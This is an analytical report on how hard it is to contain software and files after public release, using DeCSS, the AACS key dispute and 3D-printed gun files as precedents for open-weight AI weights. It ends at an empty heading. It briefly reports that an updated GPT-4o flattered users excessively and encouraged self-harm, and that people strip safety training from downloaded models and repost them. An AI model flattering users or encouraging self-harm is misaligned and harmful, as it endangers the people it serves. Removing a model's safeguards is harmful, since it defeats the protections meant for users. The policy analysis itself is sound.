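# Containing software and digital content after public release: what past efforts show for open-weight AI models

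## What it means to contain something after it is public

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. The developer publishes a set of files, usually on a hosting site such as Hugging Face, and people copy them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A developer that learns of serious misuse some weeks after release can take its own download page offline the same day, but other people already have copies, often in other countries, and the developer may not know who they are.

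Containment after release is any attempt to reduce the spread or use of something the public can already copy. Owners of software and digital files have faced this problem for decades. Courts, companies and governments have tried to contain a program that decrypts DVDs, design files for 3D-printed guns, film piracy sites, a cryptocurrency service and several kinds of attack software. These are the closest precedents for AI models, though none is quite like one.

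### Why nobody can recall a downloaded file

A hosted model runs on machines that its developer controls. Users send requests to those machines and receive answers, but the weights stay there, so the developer can intervene whenever the model is used. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a host can monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, cut off a customer, investigate abuse, update the safeguards or discontinue the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version.

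Casper and colleagues compare that episode with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published and which had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face when they wrote. Each copy runs on a computer that the downloader owns or rents. It sends nothing to OpenAI and needs nothing from it, so OpenAI has no request to refuse and no account to close. If OpenAI publishes a corrected version, anyone who prefers the old one can keep it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that a host can roll out a fix to all users, while an open-weight developer cannot guarantee that users will adopt one.

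The copies also change as they spread. People train them further, merge them with other models, compress them or remove their safety training, then post the result under a new name.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open-weight releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. If a model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous after release, they advise, the response has to come through the surrounding ecosystem, which in practice means mostly the hosting platforms and the companies that deploy the model. Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open weights, wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a safety and governance organisation. Z.AI has a commercial interest in open release, so it had no obvious reason to overstate the problem.

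However, "irreversible" applies to copies that already exist. Containment efforts can still affect whether the next person finds a copy, and how easily.

### What each means of containment acts on

Nobody can delete every copy, so each method targets a single copy, a route to it, the person who publishes it, or the person who uses it.

| Means | What it acts on |
|---|---|
| Removing copies | The copy at one address, if the host cooperates |
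| Blocking access | The route: internet providers stop their customers from reaching a site that stays online |
| Delisting | The route: a search engine or catalogue drops the entry, and the file stays where it was |
| Suing or prosecuting publishers | The publisher, and others who might think of posting the same thing |
| Sanctions | The user, for whom dealing with the sanctioned party becomes illegal |
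| Matching known files | The copy, at upload: a service compares a short fingerprint of the file (a hash) with a list |

Actions with the same name can have different effects. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, point out that a legal demand to a site that stores a pirated film removes the film, whereas the same demand to a site that only links to the film removes one way of finding it. A page of links takes little work to rebuild because the films are all still online, while replacing a large store of files requires finding and uploading them again. Website blocking is always the weaker kind of action in this respect, since it removes no content.

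### The two relevant parts of the DMCA

Several of the American cases depend on the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Two of its sections are relevant here, and people often confuse them.

Section 512 shields a service that stores users' files from paying damages when those files infringe copyright, as long as the service cooperates with copyright owners. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* sets out the procedure. The owner sends a takedown notice that identifies the work and the location of the infringing material, and declares under penalty of perjury that the sender has authority to act. The service must remove the material "expeditiously" and tell the uploader. If the uploader believes the removal was a mistake, they can send a counter-notice, also under penalty of perjury. The service must then restore the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the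 owner has filed a lawsuit. The process up to that point does not require a judge. The same system covers search engines' links, so a notice can also delist material from search results.

Compliance with a takedown notice is voluntary, but a service that ignores one loses its protection from damages. That loss is serious for a large American company but perhaps irrelevant to a foreign host beyond the reach of American courts. Only the copyright owner, or someone acting for the owner, can send a notice. The Copyright Office gives the example of intimate pictures posted without consent. A person who appears in such a photograph but did not take it cannot use the procedure and has to rely on privacy law or the site's own rules. Because a notice must identify an infringement, not just a harm, a developer that had released a model under a licence allowing anyone to copy it would struggle to use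 the procedure, however badly someone was using the copy.

Section 1201 deals with digital locks. The statute, as reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, defines circumvention broadly. It covers descrambling or decrypting a work, or any other way to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" a technical measure, without the copyright owner's authority. The law bans circumventing a lock that controls access to a work, such as the encryption on a DVD, and also bans making, offering or trafficking in tools for doing so. For locks that control copying, it bans trafficking in the tools but not the act of circumvention, according to the Copyright Alliance, a rightsholders' group.

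The law makes exceptions for some reverse engineering, encryption research and security testing. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can also exempt particular uses for the next three years. Under the *Copyright Law of the United States*, these three-year exemptions cover only the act of breaking a digital lock and are no defence to a claim about tools for doing so. A teacher might therefore be free to break the lock on a film for a class, even though nobody may lawfully supply the program that breaks it.

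A section 512 notice concerns a copy of a copyrighted work at a given address. Section 1201 can apply to a program because of what it does, even if it contains none of the copyright owner's work. Section 1201 has no notice or counter-notice procedure, so the copyright owner has to go to court or persuade a host to act without a court order.

### Friction, substitution and who gives up

Friction makes use harder, but not impossible, by requiring more time, money or skill or by adding legal risk. Once something has been widely copied, friction is about the most that any method in the table can achieve. Danaher and colleagues describe how someone whose usual piracy site stops loading has to search for another, learn how it works and risk malware. People who already know other sites face less friction.

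Substitution means moving to another source, copy or tool when the usual one is unavailable. When a piracy site is blocked, a user may switch to another piracy site, get around the block or pay for a legal service. Some will just watch less. A film studio would benefit if the user paid for a legal service, but not if they switched to another piracy site.

People presumably choose among these options according to how much they want the thing. A casual user gives up or switches when access becomes moderately harder. A determined user will go to great effort or expense, or take serious risks, to keep access. Many people therefore expect containment to stop casual users and have little effect on determined ones, and Bengio and colleagues apply this idea to model weights. They write that removal from hosting platforms is "a significant barrier to many casual malicious users", while motivated actors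 can still get a copy that somebody has rehosted or stored. They cite one source for this and give no measurements. The idea is plausible, but it is best treated as a working hypothesis that the older cases can test.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* disputes that bad actors would necessarily find outlawed weights easy to obtain. It argues that they would need a platform such as Hugging Face to get the files, or servers from a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run the model, and that an American ban could reach those firms. This argument is stronger for very large models than for ones that run on a home computer. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and adapt. The Tech Policy Press article also accepts that facilities and customers outside American jurisdiction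 are an enforcement problem, and determined users are the most likely to seek out those facilities.

Determination is different from skill. Tse and colleagues sort potential misusers of a model by capability, from ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools, through skilled developers and professional teams, to actors with resources comparable to the original developer's. An unskilled person may be more determined than a well-equipped group. A more serious problem for the hypothesis is that these groups can supply each other. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and post the result for ordinary users to download. If that happens, one determined actor can remove the friction for many casual ones, and containment has to cover the reposted versions as well as the original.

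### What would count as success

The number of copies that hosts have removed is the easiest figure to collect, but it measures effort, not availability. If a host removes a thousand copies and users upload a thousand more the next day, the material is as available as before. The count can even rise because containment is failing, since each new upload gives the host another copy to remove. The Copyright Office's guidance offers two explanations for why owners might find their work online again after a successful notice. One is that they are looking at "a different instance" of the material.

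Measuring traffic to a blocked site has the same weakness. Visits to the blocked sites fell by 80 percent or more in each of the three waves of British blocking that Danaher and colleagues studied, but the effect on piracy elsewhere differed between waves.

A better measure is total use, meaning how much people use the thing, wherever they got it. Substitution measures where any lost use went. Time to recovery is how long use or availability takes to return to its old level. A six-week drop may help a lot if defenders need that long to repair a flaw, but very little otherwise.

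The usual reason for containing something is to reduce harm, which is also the hardest outcome to observe. Harm may not fall when total use does. For example, total use of a model could collapse because ten thousand hobbyists abandoned it, while the twenty people using it for fraud carried on.

Even the total use of open-weight models is hard to establish. Download counts miss copies shared elsewhere and include files that nobody ever ran. Casper and colleagues list the difficulty of tracking real-world spread and use among the main obstacles to managing these models.

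### Separating the effect of a measure from everything else

If visits to legal film services rise after a court orders a piracy site blocked, the cause could be something else, such as a popular new service that opened that month. To separate the block's effect from other causes, economists often use difference-in-differences, which compares changes in a more affected group with changes in a less affected one.

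Here is an invented example. The figures are average monthly visits per person to legal film services.

| Group | Before the block | After the block | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Heavy users of the blocked site | 10 | 16 | +6 |
| People who rarely used it | 8 | 11 | +3 |

A plain before-and-after comparison of the heavy users would credit the block with six extra visits. But people who rarely used the site, and for whom the block changed almost nothing, added three visits as well. The estimate is what remains after subtracting their change:

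(16 − 10) − (11 − 8) = 3 extra visits per month.

The subtraction assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the block, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the groups were already drifting apart in the months before the block. If heavy users had been gaining two more visits than the others over each earlier period of the same length, two of the three extra visits may be a continuation of that trend, which would leave only one due to the block.

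The estimate will be too low if news of the block also pushed some of the light users towards legal services, because that part of the effect appears in both rows and the subtraction removes it.

The blocks covered nearly every internet user in Britain, so Danaher and colleagues had no unaffected group to compare with. They used a graded version of the method, testing whether people who had visited the blocked sites more often beforehand changed their behaviour more afterwards. For the 2014 blocks, they had browsing records from a panel of 24,620 people, whom a tracking company compensated for letting it monitor their computers. It is hard to see who could assemble a similar panel of people who run downloaded weights on their own machines, especially those who misuse them.

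## DeCSS: a banned DVD program that stayed available

DeCSS is a small free program that decrypts films on DVD. It appeared on the internet in October 1999, and the film industry spent the next four years trying to suppress it through letters, two American lawsuits and a Norwegian prosecution. The lawsuits left a public record of who posted the program, how many sites carried it and what the studios could prove about its use.

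### What the lock did and what DeCSS changed

Film studios began selling DVDs in 1997 and encrypted nearly all of them with the Content Scramble System (CSS). Only a player with the right keys could decrypt a disc. A licensing body licensed the keys to manufacturers for a modest fee, on condition that they keep the keys confidential and build players that could play a film but not copy it. When DeCSS appeared, no licensed player existed for Linux, a free operating system popular with programmers.

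The fullest account of how DeCSS came about is Judge Lewis Kaplan's opinion in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only by their online pseudonyms reverse-engineered a licensed software player and found the keys and the decryption method. DeCSS used these to save an unencrypted copy of a film on a computer's hard disk. Johansen testified that he wanted to build a DVD player for Linux, but Kaplan was sceptical, partly because DeCSS ran on Windows.

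The studios could not easily replace the protection system on DVDs. Kaplan compared posting DeCSS to printing a bank vault's combination in a national newspaper. A bank can change the combination, but a new protection system might have made existing DVD players useless, and more than five million American households had one by then.

The studios' expert downloaded DeCSS in seconds and used it to decrypt *Sleepless in Seattle* in 20 to 45 minutes. The resulting file was far too big for most home connections, so he spent another 10 to 20 hours shrinking it to a convenient size and realigning the sound. He then swapped the film online for a copy of *The Matrix*, an exchange that took about six hours. In 2000, this work probably deterred casual copiers more than any difficulty in finding DeCSS did.

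### Letters, lawsuits and a prosecution

The industry's lawyers learned of DeCSS on 25 October 1999. Between 4 and 23 November they sent 66 letters demanding that site operators and internet providers remove the program or links to it. About 25 of the sites came down, according to the California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004). Johansen's copy disappeared around 8 November, but a link to DeCSS was back on his site a month later.

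The licensing body, the DVD Copy Control Association, sued in California on 27 December. It named every site operator it could identify, including the programmer Andrew Bunner, and argued that DeCSS contained its trade secrets. In January 2000 eight studios brought a separate case in New York under section 1201. Their main target was Eric Corley, publisher of the magazine *2600: The Hacker Quarterly*, whose website had posted DeCSS in November alongside an article about it.

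Kaplan issued a preliminary injunction against posting DeCSS on 20 January, and the California judge issued a similar order the next day. *2600* deleted the program but kept a list of links to other sites that offered it. The New York order did not cover links, because the studios had asked for that too late. Corley called the list "electronic civil disobedience" and urged readers around the world to put up mirrors. The other two original defendants in New York settled that spring and agreed neither to post DeCSS nor to link to it, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *Universal v. Reimerdes* (2009).

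After a six-day trial, Kaplan ruled for the studios in August 2000. He barred *2600* from posting DeCSS and from knowingly linking to it to spread it. Salon's *A bug in the legal code?* reported that the magazine responded by printing more than 200 addresses as plain text, so readers had to paste an address into a browser instead of clicking on it. In November 2001, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the ban, including the part about links, in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley* (2001).

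Corley's side argued that an injunction was futile because DeCSS was already widely available online. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York took the argument seriously but rejected it. Judge Kaplan reasoned that if futility were a defence, anyone facing an injunction would have reason to get as many other people as possible to break the same law. He added that a man who sets fire to a pasture cannot excuse himself by pointing to a wildfire heading the same way. He also noted that people who did not yet have DeCSS might still get it from *2600*, a busy site. The order could therefore make DeCSS somewhat harder to get, but Kaplan did not claim that it would remove the program from circulation.

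Elsewhere in the judgment, Kaplan explained why the order could not stop DeCSS from spreading, by comparing it to a disease. Closing a poisoned well ends an outbreak that comes from the well, but finding the first case accomplishes little when the disease passes from person to person. DeCSS spread from person to person, since everyone who downloaded it could pass on a perfect copy. Kaplan used the comparison to justify restricting such programs at all, but it is also a good reason to expect little from an order against one publisher.

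The California case eventually went the other way. An appeals court threw out the injunction on free-speech grounds in November 2001, as the Los Angeles Times' *Code Distribution Ruled Free Speech* reported. In August 2003 the Supreme Court of California reversed that decision in *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), assuming that trade-secret law justified the injunction, and told the lower court to check whether it did. The association dropped the case in January 2004, but the California Court of Appeal ruled anyway the following month. It found that DeCSS had spread so widely before the lawsuit that there was probably no secret left to protect.

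DeCSS had already been widely copied, which defeated the California injunction but made little difference in New York. The California case rested on a trade-secret claim, which gets weaker with every copy, while the New York case rested on Section 1201, which bans supplying a circumvention tool however common it has become. Bunner's victory therefore did not make it legal to post DeCSS, even in California, as TV Tech's *Appeals Court rules DeCSS ban violated free speech* pointed out.

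Norwegian prosecutors charged Johansen, the principal author of DeCSS, under a law against breaking into other people's data and sought a 90-day suspended sentence (InformationWeek, *Acquittal Of Norway DVD Hacker Upheld*, 2003). A court in Oslo acquitted him in January 2003, and an appeals court did the same that December (Rieber-Mohn, *Court of Appeal Decision in Norwegian DVD Case*, 2004). The case ended on 5 January 2004, when the prosecutors confirmed that they would not appeal again (EDRi, *Norway*, 2004). At that point, an American magazine was still under an order not to link to DeCSS.

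### How many copies there were

Accounts of DeCSS often describe thousands of mirrors. The documented figures are smaller.

| When | What someone counted | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 1999 | At least 118 web pages, in 11 American states and 11 countries, that had carried DeCSS or linked to it; about 93 still did | The DVD Copy Control Association, asking for an emergency order |
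| July 2000 | Nearly 500 links on *2600*'s list of sites said to offer DeCSS | Trial evidence in New York |
| After the August 2000 ruling | More than 200 addresses on *2600*'s plain-text list | Salon |

Each of these figures counts something different, so they do not form a trend. The association's count included pages that only linked to the program. *2600* checked that the sites on its list carried DeCSS or something resembling it, and the New York court found only that at least some of the links led to working copies. The shorter list after the ruling might mean mirrors had closed, or just that the magazine had dropped dead links.

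The larger estimates have less evidence behind them. The California Court of Appeal wrote that "hundreds of Web sites" had posted DeCSS by the time of the lawsuit, but the only specific count for that date in its account of the facts is the 118 pages. In its appeal brief for *2600*, the digital-rights group EFF (2001) estimated that "hundreds, perhaps thousands" of people and organisations had posted or linked to DeCSS. This was an advocate's estimate, supported by examples but no count.

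These figures indicate that the letters and the first injunctions failed to make DeCSS scarce, although they don't measure downloads. About four-fifths of the pages the association had found were still up after the letters went out. In late 2001, 22 months after the first order against *2600*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit acknowledged that the program was still widely available.

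### Shirts, songs and a very long poem

The best-remembered copies of DeCSS took unusual forms. On 28 December 1999, the day of the first hearing in California, protesters outside the courthouse handed out diskettes and fliers and made T-shirts with parts of the code on the back. Others ran contests for ideas on how to spread it. David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, kept an online gallery of versions that included a translation into English, a song and a dramatic reading. Schoen (2004) describes writing the gallery's 456-stanza haiku version, which he contributed anonymously in 2001. One prime number encoded the program, and PrimePages' *illegal prime* discusses whether a ban on the code would make the number itself illegal.

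These protests are very weak evidence about access to the program. The California Court of Appeal wrote only that the diskettes and fliers "supposedly" contained the code. A shirt printed with part of a program can't decrypt anything, and someone who wanted to copy a film would have used one of the ordinary mirrors. The protesters were arguing that a ban on a program is also a ban on text. Kaplan accepted Touretzky's evidence that source code and plain English can express the same ideas, but still banned the program because of what it did when run.

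### Did people copy more films?

The DVD format survived DeCSS and studios kept selling films on it, although the DVD Copy Control Association had told the California court that piracy with the program was "fatal to the DVD video format". The format's survival doesn't show how much copying there was.

The studios formally agreed in New York that they could not identify a single instance of someone decrypting a film with DeCSS and sending it over the internet. Their evidence was indirect. Advertisements for decrypted films first became common in late 1999, soon after DeCSS appeared, and one of the studios' investigators had downloaded between five and ten films that came from DVDs. The studios also submitted a web page listing 650 films as available for sale, trade or free download, but the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York declined to accept it as proof that the films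 were there.

Kaplan found that this evidence showed a real threat, which was probably enough for an injunction, but it is too weak to estimate the effect of DeCSS. DVD players and fast connections were spreading at the same time, and better compression had made films easier to send. People also had other ways to copy a disc, so a pirated film that came from a DVD was not necessarily decrypted with DeCSS. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit mentioned some of these other methods in a footnote, though it agreed that DeCSS was the best tool for copying a DVD.

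The effect of the injunctions is even harder to measure. The orders created no groups suitable for a difference-in-differences comparison, because people in New York and Oslo could use the same mirror sites.

### The products that courts did stop

Companies selling DVD copiers fared much worse than the people giving them away. 321 Studios sold easy-to-use copying software in ordinary shops. In February 2004 a federal judge ordered it to pull the products, as TV Tech reported, and by August the company had closed.

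In 2008 RealNetworks, an established media-software company, released a more cautious program called RealDVD. It saved a film to the buyer's hard disk but kept the copy encrypted and tied it to a few computers. A federal judge halted sales within days of the launch and granted a preliminary injunction in August 2009. RealNetworks gave up the product in a 2010 settlement.

A company like this has an address, assets and retailers that will obey a court. Most of the people running free mirrors gave the studios no comparable target. The New York court had already noted in 2000 that a few other decryption programs were circulating, and free software that could play or copy encrypted DVDs was still easy to download long after RealDVD had gone. This outcome was rather perverse, because RealDVD had limited what buyers could do with their copies, while the free programs removed the limits altogether.

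This partly supports the idea that containment stops casual users. People who would only buy a boxed program from a shop, with instructions and customer support, could no longer get one. Some presumably gave up on copying and went on playing their discs. Others must have found a free program, so the lawsuits changed where they got the software and what they paid but didn't stop them copying. No sales figures or surveys in the court rulings show how many people did each.

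The free alternatives were also not especially hard to use. The appeals judges wrote that DeCSS had "a fairly user-friendly interface". Removing a commercial product makes copying harder only to the extent that the best remaining substitute is worse, and for DVDs the difference seems to have been small.

### Whether suppression spread the program

People often cite DeCSS as an example of the "Streisand effect", in which an attempt to suppress something draws attention to it. The name comes from the singer Barbra Streisand, whose 2003 lawsuit over an aerial photograph of her house brought a huge audience to a picture that almost nobody had looked at before.

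There is good evidence that this happened with DeCSS. The California Court of Appeal said the association's lawsuit outraged programmers, who then tried to spread the code as widely as they could before trial. *2600* used the New York case to recruit mirror sites.

But DeCSS already had an audience. Programmers on the news site Slashdot were discussing ways to defeat CSS in July 1999, three months before DeCSS appeared, and one of them urged others to download some earlier decoding code and spread it before anyone could stop them. Wired News reported on DeCSS in the first days of November, as the lawyers sent their first letters. Some of the later growth would have happened without the lawsuit, but there is no way to tell how much.

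The sequence of events was clearer in a second dispute, in 2007, over a leaked secret key for AACS, the system protecting the newer HD DVD and Blu-ray discs. The body that licensed AACS demanded that websites remove the key, a 32-character code. Digg, a site where users voted for the stories they wanted on the front page, complied on 1 May and deleted posts containing it. Furious users filled the site with new ones that included the key, and by that night Digg had announced that it would stop deleting them. The key, which had interested mainly hobbyists, was now in the general news.

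The key did nothing without software to apply it, and most of the people who reposted it were probably protesting rather than using it. Unlike with CSS, the industry could change the keys on future discs. It did so, and hobbyists published a new key within weeks.

The DeCSS and AACS disputes show that suppression can backfire, not that it usually does. In both cases, a large group of technically able people already objected to the lock and could repost the material in minutes. Both cases are also famous because of the backlash, while removals that nobody protests get little attention. Even the campaign against DeCSS had successes that few people remember. About 25 of the 66 sites that received letters in November 1999 came down, and two of the three original New York defendants settled within months. To find out how often suppression backfires, a researcher would need to compile a list of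 removal demands without regard to their outcomes and count how many led to more copies.

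## Printed-gun files and the American rulings on code as speech

The First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution protects speech from government restriction, so whether an American court or legislature can stop people sharing a file depends partly on whether the file counts as speech. In the DeCSS case, a federal court accepted that source code can express ideas but still banned the program. The longest dispute over whether files count as speech concerns designs for 3D-printed guns. In February 2026, an appeals court issued a ruling in that dispute that departs from the older cases.

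### From free downloads to screened ones

Defense Distributed, a Texas company founded by Cody Wilson, publishes files for making guns and gun parts on a 3D printer. The best known are for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. From about December 2012, anyone could download the company's files for free from its website, DEFCAD.

In May 2013 the State Department demanded that the company take the files down because posting them online might amount to exporting arms data without a licence. The company complied and later sued. It failed to get an interim order against the department, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the dispute, according to the docket in Certpool's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al*. *Is Code Protected Speech?*, a law-journal article, notes that the two sides settled in 2018, before any court had resolved whether the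 First Amendment protected the files. Under the settlement, the department agreed to write an exception for the company's files into its rules, according to a Texas court order reprinted in Defense Distributed's *Appendix Volume II* (2026), a set of papers the company filed with the Supreme Court.

With the department's approval, the files went back online on the evening of 27 July 2018. New Jersey and other states sued in Washington State three days later, and the court eventually cancelled the department's actions because they broke the law on how federal agencies make decisions. New Jersey's attorney general had also written to the company, threatening legal action under the state's public nuisance and negligence laws unless it stopped publishing the files "for use by New Jersey residents" by 1 August (Judge Krause, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, 2026). The files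 came down for everyone on 31 July.

Defense Distributed then turned its website into a shop and sent the files to customers by post on USB drives and SD cards. In November 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute gun-printing files to anyone in the state who is not registered or licensed as a gun manufacturer. The statute covers digital instructions "that may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or a gun part. A 2022 amendment raised the offence from the third degree to the more serious second degree, according to Josh C in *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*. Downloads resumed in March 2020, but the company now screens visitors and sends the files by encrypted transfer. It refuses people outside the United States and people in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence.

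### How far the files went on circulating

The only figures come from the company's own complaint.

| Period | How the company distributed the files | What the company alleges about volume |
|---|---|---|
| December 2012 to May 2013 | Free download, no screening | Millions of downloads |
| 27 to 31 July 2018 | Free download, no screening | Hundreds of thousands of downloads |
| August to November 2018 | Drives and cards by post | No figure |
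| Since 27 March 2020 | Encrypted transfer after screening | At least 16,354 files on offer by May 2023, with no download count |

Defense Distributed also alleges that many recipients have republished the files on their own websites and that simple Google searches find them "with ease". The company had a reason to make these claims in its lawsuit, because a restriction looks harder to justify if it achieves nothing. Nobody appears to have audited the download counts. The claim about Google is more credible, if only because the other side could easily have checked it.

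If the figures are roughly right, the company offered unrestricted downloads for about half a year in total, long enough for other people to take over the supply. New Jersey's measures did change the original publisher's behavior. DEFCAD now refuses downloads to unlicensed New Jersey residents, who have to look elsewhere, but that is a small obstacle for anyone who can use a search engine.

The threat of prosecution probably had more effect on people who wanted to stay within the law. The Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group that sued alongside the company, said some of its members wanted to receive and republish the files but held back because of New Jersey's threats. Krause dismissed the plaintiffs' claim about the right to bear arms because the complaint did not identify anyone who had tried to print a gun and failed. That omission is weak evidence that the statute stopped no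 one from printing, since lawyers choose what to put in a complaint and a person who had tried to print a gun illegally would have good reason not to be named in it.

### Bernstein and Junger: source code as speech

The idea that code is speech comes from disputes over encryption in the 1990s. American export rules required a licence to publish certain encryption software online, and two professors challenged those rules.

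Programmers read and write source code, which another program must translate into object code before a computer can use it. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the western United States, held that encryption source code was expression. The court reasoned that cryptographers used source code to state their ideas precisely and to let colleagues check them, and that the evidence showed they preferred it for that purpose. It gave no opinion on object code, because the parties had supplied no evidence that anyone used it to express anything. One judge dissented and called encryption source code a tool for building a machine.

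The court also found that the licensing rule was a prior restraint, meaning a government order or licensing requirement that prevents publication rather than punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints on speech are unconstitutional, largely because they let an official suppress material that no judge or jury has found unlawful. *Is Code Protected Speech?* makes the same objection to the State Department's control of gun files, arguing that a licensing scheme is unconstitutional if it gives officials unchecked discretion and lacks procedural safeguards.

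*Bernstein* has little formal authority. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place.

The Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Peter Junger wanted to put encryption source code on his website to show how computers work. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code in general because programmers exchange ideas through it. It compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but which musicians use to communicate. Unlike the *Bernstein* majority, the Sixth Circuit did not require evidence that people in the field used the code that way. It recognised that code also makes computers do things, but said this mattered later, when a court asks whether the government's reasons justify the restriction. It sent the case back to the trial court for that stage without deciding whether the export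 rules were valid.

### Corley and Bunner: why speech can still lose

The appeal over DeCSS, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), shows how the later stage works. As Krause summarises the case, the Second Circuit sorted code by who receives it. A command to a computer is never protected speech. A program's communication to its user may be protected, depending on whether it conveys something to the user's mind. Code that one programmer shares with another is speech, and here the court did not distinguish between source code and object code.

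DeCSS therefore counted as speech, and the court tested the ban under intermediate scrutiny. This standard requires the government to have a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and the restriction must not burden much more speech than that interest requires. The ban passed because section 1201 applied to DeCSS only for its "capacity to instruct a computer to decrypt" DVDs, which the court did not regard as speech. The court treated links similarly. A link tells readers where a page is, which is speech, but it also takes them there when they click, and the order could restrict links because of that second function.

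In the trade-secret case against Andrew Bunner, California's highest court agreed in 2003 that DeCSS was speech, but held that an injunction could still be valid because it would protect a secret, not target anyone's opinions. In 2004 the lower court found that there was probably no secret left to protect, and so held that the injunction had been an unlawful prior restraint on Bunner's speech. It added that posting something online does not always destroy a secret, for example if the post is so obscure or short-lived that the people who would value the information never learn of it.

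### The Third Circuit's ruling of February 2026

Defense Distributed first sued over New Jersey's letter in July 2018. For years, the appeals rulings dealt with procedure, mainly whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey. The first appeals ruling on the free-speech claim came on 12 February 2026, when the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, ruled against the company.

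Krause, writing for all three judges, agreed with the older cases that the First Amendment can cover code. She rejected the idea that courts should assume it does. Anyone who wants that protection must first show that the particular use of code at issue communicates ideas, and "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent" falls outside the First Amendment altogether. A court has to look at:

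- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code
- how people use it
- who is communicating through it, and with whom
- the purpose for which it operates
- what, if anything, it communicates

Krause thought that *Junger*'s comparison of code with music failed because a score has no purely functional use, while some code has only functional uses. She also borrowed the law professor Orin Kerr's example that robbing a bank would be a very instructive way to teach bank robbery but still wouldn't be speech. Navigational charts were a closer comparison. An earlier court had distinguished a chart, which a pilot relies on like a compass, from a book about mushrooms, which conveys its author's thoughts.

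The court did not decide whether gun files are speech, saying the company's complaint gave it too little information. The complaint listed many file formats and described the files as technical, scientific, artistic and political expression, but didn't explain what each kind of file contained, how people used it or what ideas it conveyed. Some of the material was plain text about firearms law, which the New Jersey statute does not restrict. The trial judge had told the company what was missing and offered it a chance to amend the complaint. The company declined, so the Third Circuit upheld a final dismissal.

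Each side has described the outcome in its own favour. Everytown Law, part of a gun-control organisation that filed a brief supporting New Jersey, announced that the court had found no constitutional barrier to regulating such files. The plaintiffs, in the Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026), attributed the dismissal largely to "legal technicalities". Josh C, who edits a firearms news site, is closer to the text of the ruling when he calls it narrower than a finding that all gun design files are unprotected. It settles what a publisher must prove, and a better-prepared publisher might succeed. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the decision even improves technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code, provided that judges find the code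 expressive enough.

### The objection that function belongs later

In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the company's lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), argue that the Third Circuit should have first asked whether the code communicates something to people. If it does, they say, the First Amendment covers it even if it also works as a tool, and a court should consider the tool's effects later, when it decides whether the government may restrict the code.

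Blackman and Flores point to how courts treat threats and incitement. Both can cause serious harm, yet courts ask when the government may punish them rather than first declaring that the words aren't speech. Blackman and Flores also argue that the new test is hardest on publishers of unfamiliar technology, who have to give something like an expert technical account in their first court filing, before either side has gathered evidence.

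The order of the steps determines who has to prove what. If a court considers the code's function only after finding that the First Amendment covers the code, New Jersey must explain its interest and show that the statute does not restrict much more speech than necessary. If the court considers function first and the publisher fails to show that the code is expressive, the state does not have to justify the statute. Even when the First Amendment covers the code, the publisher can still lose, as the ban on DeCSS showed.

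Krause's main reply is that a blanket rule would be unworkable, since laws against spreading viruses and ransomware don't violate the First Amendment merely because programmers wrote the software. *Junger* weakens this argument, because a court following it would apply First Amendment scrutiny to a ransomware law and almost certainly uphold it. The petition's complaint about the burden on publishers is also weaker here than it might be in other cases, because the company turned down the chance to add the missing facts.

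Blackman and Flores have good grounds for saying that the Third Circuit disagrees with the Sixth, since Krause openly rejected *Junger*'s reasoning. They also claim support from the Second Circuit, which is only partly right because *Corley* itself put commands to a computer outside the First Amendment. The gun files don't fit neatly into either position. The company says that they are "mere information stores" which do nothing until a person supplies a printer, software, materials and a good deal of judgment, but it also says that some of them are ready to go into a printer.

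### The Supreme Court petition and California's suit

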